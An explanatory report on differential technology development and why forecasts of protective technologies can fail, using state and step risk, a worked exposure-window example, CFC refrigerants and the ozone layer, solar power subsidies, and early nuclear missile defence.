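# Why forecasts of which technologies will help safety can be wrong

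## Steering technology by forecast

Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, so that the protective ones arrive first. Anyone who pays for research or regulates it can do this, and governments that subsidised solar and wind power to displace fossil fuels have arguably done so for decades without using the term. Ordinary safety regulation sets conditions on the use of existing technologies, whereas differential technology development tries to influence which technologies exist at a given date, so it depends on forecasts about technologies that nobody has built yet.

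The practice is much older than the name. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also spread knowledge of how to defend a city under siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

### From a remark about bans to a proposal for research policy

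The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought bans were weak because, if a technology has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, someone will probably develop it whatever others agree. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a little cheating does little harm, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild, since one breach could end humanity. People can still influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that reduce the hazards of others.

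He applied this to nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble objects to atomic precision, and to biotechnology. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the offensive version, because it is very hard to make something secret again once many people know it. In biotechnology, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible. He counted a development as neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country got it first.

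In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence, an artificial intellect far beyond the human one, among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that technologies sort cleanly into safe and dangerous, and suspects that few people would now include work on superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He wonders whether such classifications simply follow whichever danger people are discussing, since around 2002 many worried in public about nanotechnology and fewer about AI.

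Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to science policy in *Differential technology development*. They observed that efforts at "responsible innovation" had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, and they considered the whole portfolio instead. Some technologies lower the risks of others, so a funder can improve safety by "affecting their relative timing" without changing the dangerous technology itself. This can help even when a harmful technology is already widespread, as low-emission energy did long after coal came into use. They wrote that the approach requires someone to anticipate or identify the technologies' impacts and someone to be able to shift their timing, and they found that both are "sometimes viable".

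That verdict was modest, and Sandbrink and colleagues presented the idea more modestly with each version of the paper. They called it a "principle" in the 2022 subtitle and a "consideration" in the December 2023 revision, where it was one lens that might suggest options for a fuller assessment. In the peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they also dropped the original name.

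### Three kinds of protective technology

In this report, a protective technology is any technology that people advance because they expect it to reduce a risk. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology. For instance, carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust. A defensive technology reduces the harm a dangerous thing does without changing the thing itself. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, which doesn't change how a car drives. A substitute technology provides the same benefit as a risky one with less risk, as when a solar panel generates electricity without burning anything.

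These categories overlap (a seat belt protects its wearer but is part of the car), but the distinction is useful because each kind depends on different people. A safety technology works only if the makers or operators of the dangerous technology install it and keep it switched on. People at risk can often adopt a defensive technology, such as a vaccine, without the attacker's cooperation. A substitute has to attract users of the risky product, which usually depends on price and convenience.

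Permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began to fit to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, show how much a safety technology can depend on its operators. According to Sandberg, the military resented the locks, implementation lagged for years, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. He draws from this the security engineering rule that designers should build safety in from the start, because a project's early choices soon become hard to change and late additions are often ineffective.

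### Why the order of arrival looks like the thing to influence

Much of the emphasis on timing comes from Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. He proposed that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide.

The conjecture is about capabilities. It would be plainly false about machines, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple devices that nobody will ever make. A capability such as powered flight or gene editing can be achieved with any of several designs. Sandberg gives examples of capabilities that arrived long after people imagined them. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before the helicopter. J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1923 about using genetics to enhance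 human beings, and He Jiankui has since edited the human germline without any state's oversight. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

Examples like these can't establish the conjecture, because nobody keeps a list of the capabilities that were never developed. A better argument for it is what Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each develop something that none of them should, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This chance approaches certainty as the number of laboratories grows, even if none of them is malicious. Sandberg uses the same reasoning in favour of protective technology, since a good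 project needs only one funder to see its worth. He is right, but a harmful project can also go ahead if just one funder mistakes it for a protective one.

The record of bans loosely fits the conjecture. None of the bans in Sandberg's survey was fully effective, but they tended to hold where the technology needed large and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where a single authority could decide and enforce. Human reproductive cloning has stayed rare largely because demand is so low. States agreed in 1995 to outlaw blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and interest in them still appears low. Bans on cheap, portable and desirable things worked badly, as did the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict the export of strong encryption.

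That last finding is less damning than it sounds. Nielsen argues that Bostrom dismissed partial bans too quickly, since people have good reason to fit locks on their houses even though locks won't stop a determined burglar. The conjecture sets no date for when a technology will be developed, so it is compatible with a ban that delays one by fifteen years. For anyone who cares about the order in which technologies arrive, that delay may be all they need from a ban.

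If the conjecture is even roughly right, a dangerous capability will arrive eventually, and only the order in which technologies arrive remains open. Even if the conjecture is wrong, order matters among the technologies that do arrive. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages and the peoples of the Americas escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought. He sees no strong obstacle to vaccines having come first. He also imagines space rockets coming before nuclear weapons, with at least some chance of settlements off the planet by the time nuclear war became possible.

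Technologies can't be developed in just any order. A telescope needs clear glass, so no funding decision could have produced the telescope first. Progress on one technology may also bring another closer, which is called technology coupling and can spoil an attempt to advance the first alone. But many technologies develop slowly and independently, and some are known to be possible long before anybody invests in them. The workshops of Babbage's day, for example, could probably have made the parts for his machine accurately enough, but it was built well over a century later. Such a long gap gives people a lot of opportunity to influence when a technology arrives.

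Accelerating technologies gets more attention than delaying them, partly for political reasons. Researchers resist threats to their funding and pursue new funding when it is offered. Sandberg thinks acceleration is easier to win support for, and it leaves scientists freer than delay would.

### State risk and step risk

We can know which technology should come first without knowing whether sooner is better than later. On the question of timing, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risk from step risk, and later writers often use this distinction. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, while step risk arises once, in passing from one condition to the next.

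Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, explains that a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. With a constant rate of r per year over T years, the total risk is 1 − e^(−rT). The only ways to lower it are to reduce the rate or to leave the dangerous condition sooner. The first launch of a very powerful AI system would be a step risk. The danger would depend on how well people had prepared by the day of the launch, and waiting does not in itself add to the risk.

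State risk gives a reason to hurry toward whatever ends it, while step risk gives a reason to delay, provided that people use the delay to prepare. A recommendation can therefore reverse when someone changes their view of the relative size of the two risks. Bostrom's 2002 case for an early superintelligence was essentially a state-risk argument, with nanotechnology as the dangerous condition. By 2014, according to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 27*, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. Faster progress in computer hardware now seemed undesirable to him on the whole.

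*Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presents a simple model in which a small change in the risk from AI can determine whether getting advanced AI sooner reduces overall risk. The model uses a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. It spreads the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumes that safe advanced AI would make those other risks negligible. Getting AI a year sooner then avoids about 0.16 points of that other risk. This reduces overall risk if losing a year of preparation adds less than that to the risk from AI.

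Open Philanthropy guessed, as one possibility, that 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year of research then adds 0.125 percentage points of risk, and speeding up makes the world slightly safer. If halving the risk would take 15 years instead, each lost year adds 0.167 points, and speeding up makes the world slightly more dangerous. Whether a technology lowers or raises risk on balance can therefore depend on a difference that seems very hard to measure.

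Open Philanthropy concluded only that the net effect was unclear, and it had little confidence in the survey figures. The assumption that risk is spread evenly over time is also weak. If AI would arrive in 2050 by default and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI would have arrived first anyway.

### Five forecasts

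There is one more complication to name. Second-guessing means choosing a policy for the reaction it is predicted to provoke in others, even against its direct effect, as in Eric Drexler's argument for starting dangerous research early so that society prepares. Even a funder who wants nothing to do with such manoeuvres has to predict reactions, since they will come anyway. A decision to pay for a protective technology therefore needs five forecasts:

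1. Somebody can build it.
2. Funding makes it arrive sooner than it would have otherwise.
3. It works as intended once people use it.
4. The work on it does not also advance the danger.
5. Other people do not react in ways that cancel the gain.

Sandberg borrows a test from the literature on technological fixes to judge whether a technology can be built. Research is most likely to succeed when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. If the solution needs entirely new tools, they may take too long to develop or never arrive.

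Whether extra funding speeds up a technology depends on the state of its field. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg warns against generalising from them, because an arms race drove both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. A neglected field is more promising for an ordinary funder, because the first studies in a new area tend to find a great deal, while later ones have to be ever larger to find anything new. Sandberg adds that unglamorous work is often a good sign.

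A technology is more likely to work as intended if it acts directly on the cause of the harm and people can agree on what success would look like. It also has to spread to wherever the danger is. The nuclear locks set to a row of zeros would be a failure of this forecast, because they were well engineered but gave no protection.

Some safety research also makes the dangerous technology more capable, cheaper or more attractive, an effect called spillover. Specialists can miss such connections even when their job is to find them. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. He was told that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.

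Reactions are probably the hardest of the five to foresee. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. This was a forecast of how people would respond to the weapon, and it was badly wrong.

Forecasting can still work, and Sandberg thinks it works better when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. Long before 1945, physicists could tell from the difference in energy scale alone that a nuclear weapon would be far more powerful than a chemical one. His clearest current case for differential technology development is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and few other proposals look as good on all five counts. A large quantum computer would clearly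 break much of the encryption now in use, the replacement builds on existing methods, and designing better codes does little to bring quantum computers nearer.

The forecasts also differ in how much harm they do when they are wrong. If nobody can build the technology, or if it would have come just as soon without the grant, the funder has wasted money. If it fails in use, people may also take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Misjudging spillover or reactions is worse, because either mistake can leave the world in more danger than if the funder had done nothing.

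### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers illustrates the last point. A dangerous technology arrives 5 years before adequate protection against it. During this exposure window, the state risk of catastrophe is 2% a year, so the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

Each of two proposed research projects would bring protection sooner, but would also have some spillover that brings the danger sooner. The window between the danger's arrival and the protection's shrinks by the number of years earlier the protection arrives, and grows by the number of years earlier the danger arrives.

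| | Protection arrives earlier by | Danger arrives earlier by | Exposure window | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 years | 0 years | 5 years | 9.5% |
| First project | 2 years | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 6.8% |
| Second project | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years | 11.3% |

The second project brings protection forward by a year, as its backers promised. But it also brings the danger forward by two years, so the total risk goes up. On these assumptions, a project helps only if it brings protection forward by more time than it brings the danger forward.

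The calculation makes the first project look better than it might be, because it keeps the yearly risk at 2% regardless of what anyone does. If rivals see the protection coming and rush to act before it is ready, the risk during the shorter window could rise to 3% a year. The total would then be 1 − e^(−0.105), or about 10.0%, which is worse than with no project. A rise to just under 2.9% would be enough to cancel the project's benefit.

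## Two safer substitutes: CFC refrigerants and solar power

A substitute for a risky technology can bring a new danger that nobody was looking for. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace poisonous and flammable refrigerants, but CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer. Solar panels have so far done roughly what their backers hoped, although for years official forecasters badly misjudged how many would be installed and how much they would cost.

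### A refrigerant that was safe to breathe

A refrigerator cools its contents by letting a liquid evaporate inside it, then compresses the vapour and turns it back into liquid outside. The liquid has to boil at a suitable temperature, and in the 1920s most of the candidates were dangerous. Sulphur dioxide and ammonia were corrosive and toxic, methyl chloride was toxic and flammable, and ethylene was flammable, so a leak in a kitchen could kill people in their sleep.

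Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who had earlier introduced leaded petrol, looked for a better refrigerant for Frigidaire, the company's refrigerator business. He and his colleague Albert Henne tested compounds for properties including boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. They could calculate from a Belgian chemist's old data that dichlorodifluoromethane, now known as CFC-12, should boil at the right temperature. Its toxicity was the main unknown, according to EBSCO's reference article, and they had to make some to test it.

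Midgley had obtained several bottles of antimony trifluoride, which was used to make the refrigerant, but only one was pure. The reference publisher Salem Press reports that he happened to use the pure one first, and the product did not harm the test animals. The impure ingredient gave off toxic gases, so if he had started with a different bottle, he might well have abandoned the compound.

More careful testing followed. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American product-safety organisation, tested for the short exposure to a high concentration that a householder, repairman or firefighter might suffer. It put groups of 12 guinea pigs in graded concentrations of refrigerant and removed three from each group after five minutes, half an hour, one hour and two hours. It then watched the survivors or examined their organs over the next two to ten days. The US Bureau of Mines ran its own study, and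 in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) thanked Midgley for suggesting the study and advising them during the experiments.

The finding was right despite the apparent conflict of interest. Two years later, *Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane* (Yant, 1932) still referred to CFC-12's "remarkably low toxicity". Midgley made the same point to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and the chemical company Du Pont set up a joint firm, which began production that December.

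Sayers and his colleagues stated that they had first examined health and explosion hazards, because the new refrigerant was meant to reduce them. They also noted that the public would be widely exposed to a new kind of chemical. But by exposure they meant breathing the vapour, which was not how the refrigerant caused harm.

### How a harmless gas destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage the DNA of plants and animals. CFC-12 destroys ozone in four steps.

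1. **Stability.** CFC-12 does not burn, hardly dissolves in rain and does not react with the chemicals that clear most pollutants out of the lower atmosphere. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains, CFCs circulate there for decades without breaking down.
2. **Transport.** Winds mix the gas around the world, although its molecules are heavier than air. Rising air in the tropics slowly carries some of it into the stratosphere.
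3. **Release of chlorine.** High in the stratosphere, above most of the ozone, short-wave ultraviolet light is strong enough to split the molecule: CCl₂F₂ + light → CClF₂ + Cl.
4. **Catalytic loss.** The free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, and then loses it to another oxygen atom, ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The net result is O₃ + O → 2O₂, and the chlorine atom is free to start again.

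Small quantities matter because of the last step, which lets one chlorine atom destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound such as hydrogen chloride.

An additional mechanism destroys ozone over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air, and clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from less reactive compounds into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys a great deal of ozone within weeks.

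No toxicity test of the 1930s could have revealed the damage to the ozone layer. The guinea pigs spent at most two hours in a chamber at ground level, without the ozone and strong ultraviolet light of the stratosphere. A larger or longer experiment of the same kind would only have made people more confident that CFC-12 was safe. CFC-12 was safe in a kitchen because it did not react with other substances, and for the same reason it could reach the stratosphere intact.

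### The warning, the hole and the treaty

In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, using a sensitive detector he had invented. He and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up. They worked out the steps above, apart from the polar clouds, and in June 1974 they warned that continued use would deplete the ozone layer. By then industry was making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year. Much of it went into spray cans, a use that hardly existed in 1930.

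Molina and Rowland were right about the sign of the effect, meaning whether a technology lowers or raises risk on balance, but estimates of its size kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Someone who followed only these estimates would have thought by 1984 that the problem was shrinking.

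In May 1985, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was thinning sharply every spring. Atmospheric models had not predicted this because they left out the chemistry of polar clouds. Satellite data showed how fast the ozone hole had deepened. According to NASA, the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units (the usual measure of overhead ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

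Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals, on 16 September 1987. Under the original text, industrial countries only had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out by 1996, with more time for developing countries. The original cuts would not have been enough, so it was very important that the parties could tighten the treaty as the science improved.

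### The substitute for the substitute

Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. According to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the UN's Ozone Secretariat, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year in 2016, mainly because HFCs were replacing the older chemicals and the world was buying more cooling equipment. Without controls, according to the same briefing, yearly HFC emissions would have grown from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

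Replacing CFCs with HFCs helped the climate as well as the ozone layer, compared with continuing to use CFCs, so I think it is unfair to describe the switch as the same mistake made twice, as people often do. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the planet roughly 10,000 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, which replaced it in refrigerators and car air conditioners, warms the planet around 1,300 to 1,500 times as much as carbon dioxide. The warming effect was not a surprise either, since the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat. HFCs are worse than refrigerants that neither destroy ozone nor warm the planet, but those took time to develop for every use.

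In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the Protocol. The Kigali Amendment commits them to cut HFC production and consumption by 80 to 85% from their baselines, the richer countries by 2036 and the rest by 2045 or 2047. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. It reports that 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the amendment, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

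### How the ozone layer is doing

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These widely used dates come from the 2022 edition of an assessment that the organization and the UN Environment Programme produce every four years. The executive summary of the newest edition is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

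The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 Antarctic hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a peak shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest on record, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, told ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. That comparison is more informative than the ranking because it holds the weather fixed.

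A forecast built into the treaty has also gone wrong. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material for other products because they assumed only 0.5% would escape. Reimann and colleagues project that 3.6% will escape over the rest of this century if nothing changes. That could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Some of the products made from these chemicals are HFCs and the newer refrigerants that are replacing them.

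### How governments made solar power cheap

Solar cells powered satellites in the late 1950s but were far too expensive for almost any use on the ground. After the oil shock of 1973, Japan and the United States paid for research and bought early panels, more out of worry about energy supply than about the climate. Japan began to subsidise household roof panels in 1994. Germany went further in 2000 by requiring grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The price was initially set at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, and German electricity customers paid the difference. Chinese manufacturers, with help from local governments and state banks, built large factories to serve this demand, and from 2011 China also guaranteed a price for solar electricity.

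The case for buying an expensive product on purpose rests on the experience curve, an observed regularity in which the price of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. For solar modules the fall has been about 20%. As a formula,

P = P₀ × 0.8ⁿ, with n = log₂(x / x₀),

where P₀ is the price when cumulative shipments are x₀, and n is the number of doublings since then. Suppose that a module costs $1.00 per watt when the world has shipped 100 gigawatts. At 200 gigawatts it should cost $0.80, at 400 it should cost $0.64 and at 800 about $0.51. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, bring the price down to about 11 cents.

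If the curve is causal, an early subsidy makes every later panel cheaper for everyone. But the price may instead fall by a fixed percentage every year, however many panels people buy. Because solar output has grown roughly exponentially, that would produce almost the same curve. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two rules on 62 technologies and found that they predicted costs almost equally well. If the price depended only on time, the German subsidy would have bought panels without making them cheaper.

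To separate the two, we need to know why costs fell. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke the cost of a module down into factors such as silicon use, cell efficiency and factory size. They attributed about 60% of the decline between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. The exact share depends on their modelling choices, but bigger factories need customers, so the subsidies probably helped.

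### Wrong numbers, right direction

Early official hopes for solar power were too high. In 1979, President Carter set a goal of getting a fifth of America's energy from solar and other renewable sources by 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 6%, nearly all of it from dams and from burning wood and other plant matter.

Later forecasts of solar capacity were too low rather than too high. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had around 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024, about eight times the projection for 2030. The IEA says such scenarios assume no new policies and are not predictions. But it raised them repeatedly during the 2010s and they were usually still too low, which policy changes don't fully explain.

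Forecasts of solar power's cost were no better. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the kind of model that climate assessments rely on. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to about 80% over ten years, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

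The errors about deployment and cost probably reinforced each other. Growth from 23 to 244 gigawatts is 3.4 doublings, which under the 20% rule cuts the price to about 47% of its starting level (0.8^3.4). Anyone who expected those doublings to take until 2030 would expect panels to still be expensive in 2016, and would therefore expect people to buy few of them. Module prices fell by around 80% in those years, which is more than the rule implies. A US Department of Energy target proved more accurate than others' projections. In 2011 the department aimed to cut the cost of electricity from large solar plants to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020, and in 2017 it announced that it had succeeded.

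None of these errors changed whether solar power was worth having. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, put typical emissions over a plant's whole life at 48 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for large solar plants, 490 for gas and 820 for coal. Even if the true solar figure were ten times higher, solar would still emit less than coal and about as much as gas.

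### What critics count against solar

Some objections concern the manufacture and disposal of the panels. Much of the manufacturing is in China and runs on coal power, which the life-cycle figures are meant to include. Around 2020, about 45% of the world's solar-grade silicon came from Xinjiang, where there is serious evidence of forced labour. Since 2022 the United States has barred goods from the region unless the importer can prove they were made without it. Old panels will also become waste, perhaps as much as 78 million tonnes in total by 2050, according to an early estimate by the International Renewable Energy Agency. By comparison, coal plants produce several hundred million tonnes of ash every year.

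Another objection is that a fast-growing solar industry can use more energy than it supplies. If capacity grows by a fraction g each year and a panel has a payback time of T years, meaning it takes that long to generate the energy used to make it, the industry uses more energy than it generates whenever g × T is greater than 1. With growth of 40% and a payback time of three years, the product is 1.2. Dale and Benson (2013), in *Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry*, estimated that the industry had probably only just become a net producer of electricity. So for a while solar power's short-term effect was negative, and it became positive because payback times kept falling.

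Solar panels also work only when the sun shines. When a region has many of them, they all produce at midday, so the price of electricity at that hour falls sharply and each new panel is worth less than the one before. Solar power also requires spending on batteries, power lines or backup plants. The price of a module therefore understates the cost of running a country on solar power, though cheaper batteries have weakened this objection.

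The most direct objection to solar as a substitute is that it has added to fossil fuels more than it has replaced them. Emissions from burning fossil fuels rose again in 2025, and current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to the UN report covered in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A substitute removes the need for the old product but doesn't stop people from using it, and whaling is a discouraging precedent. Sandberg cites petroleum as the substitute that made whale oil unnecessary, but whalers with engine-driven ships killed far more whales in the twentieth century than those with sailing ships had in the nineteenth.

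Still, rising emissions don't show that solar power made the problem worse, though they are evidence against the hope that solar alone would solve it. The right comparison is with a world that has the same demand for electricity but no cheap solar power, and it is hard to see how people in that world would burn less coal and gas.

### Why one forecast held and the other failed

For solar power, it was easier to forecast whether the technology would help than how much. CFCs show that this depends on including every large effect. Forecasting whether a technology will help means adding up its good and bad effects and seeing which side is larger. When the gap is wide, errors in the individual estimates don't matter much. But an omitted effect could be any size, and the forecast for CFCs omitted their damage to the ozone layer.

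Whether a technology does more good than harm can also depend on how much of it people use. If people had only ever used CFCs in household refrigerators, little ozone would have been lost, and the lives saved from poisonous leaks might well have outweighed that loss. The harm became serious because CFCs were cheap and safe to handle, so people all over the world used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners. Someone in 1930 who understood the chemistry perfectly would still have needed to forecast sales to predict the overall effect. For solar panels, the emissions from making them and the emissions they avoid both grow roughly in line with the number of panels, so a bad sales forecast mostly affects the estimate of how much good they do.

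In 1930, people could have known more than Midgley did about the risk CFCs posed to the ozone layer, but probably not enough to foresee the damage. Physicists had identified the layer before the First World War, and that same year Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone. Chemists had also seen chlorine speed up the breakdown of ozone in the laboratory. But no instrument could measure traces of CFCs in the air, and a refrigeration engineer had no reason to consult a theorist of the upper atmosphere. By contrast, a solar panel's main benefit comes from burning nothing, and its main drawbacks are those of factories, mines and power grids, which people had long known about.

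The harms also came to light at very different speeds. The warning came 44 years after CFC-12 was first produced commercially, and the ozone hole was discovered 55 years after. When Germany's solar subsidies turned out more expensive than planned, the extra cost appeared on the next electricity bills, and the government could cut the rate for new installations within months.

The last difference is how easily the harm can be undone. A country can take down a solar farm or stop paying for new ones, but it can't remove CFC-12 from the atmosphere, where the gas lasts about a century. The Antarctic ozone layer will therefore need almost 80 years from the signing of the treaty to recover. Even this outcome was fairly lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that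 if industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

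## Missile defence: when protection provokes a stronger attack

CFCs damaged the ozone layer through chemistry that nobody had thought of and that did not depend on anyone's plans. When a country builds a defence against nuclear missiles, however, its rivals can anticipate the defence and change their forces, which may leave the country in more danger than before.

### Why a partial shield can be worse than none

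Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening to retaliate. Each side keeps enough weapons in hardened silos and submarines that some would survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities. As long as both sides have such a second-strike force, neither gains by attacking first.

A missile shield that can't stop every warhead works much better against the few left after a surprise attack than against a full attack. Suppose that countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads, that a surprise attack by either would destroy 90% of the other's, and that A builds a shield able to stop 100. If B strikes first with all its warheads, 900 get through and A is destroyed anyway. If A strikes first, B has only 100 warheads left and the shield can stop them all, so the shield saves A only if A starts the war.

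B cannot be sure that A will never do this. To restore the retaliation it had before, B must have 200 warheads left after a surprise attack, so it has to double its arsenal to 2,000. Even if A never meant to attack, it now faces a possible first strike of 2,000 warheads, of which its shield would stop 100. B could also plan to launch as soon as its radars show an attack, which risks a war over a false alarm, or plan to strike first in a crisis.

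Soviet planners seem to have reasoned this way in the late 1960s, although their concern was that their missiles were vulnerable, not that the United States had a shield. They had about 1,000 light missiles and 200 heavy ones, and a pre-emptive strike was apparently their main option. According to *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021), they had no hope of disarming the United States, but striking first was the only way to be sure of delivering any warheads.

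In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others less safe. He thought the dilemma was mildest when defence was easier than attack and when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nuclear weapons make that distinction harder, because a submarine full of missiles aimed at cities can help keep the peace and an interceptor that can only destroy incoming warheads may threaten it. Nielsen lists both among the technologies that thoughtful people classify in opposite ways.

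### The first shields and the 1972 treaty

The US Army had an anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) system called Nike-Zeus almost ready to deploy when Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961. He declined to deploy it and put the money into further research. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union began to build a system, which NATO called Galosh, around Moscow.

At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States would answer Soviet defences with more offensive missiles. By McNamara's account, Kosygin was furious and replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. In a speech that September, McNamara described how each superpower built weapons in response to the other's, and announced a light American missile defence system against China. President Nixon redirected the system in 1969 to protect missile silos and renamed it Safeguard.

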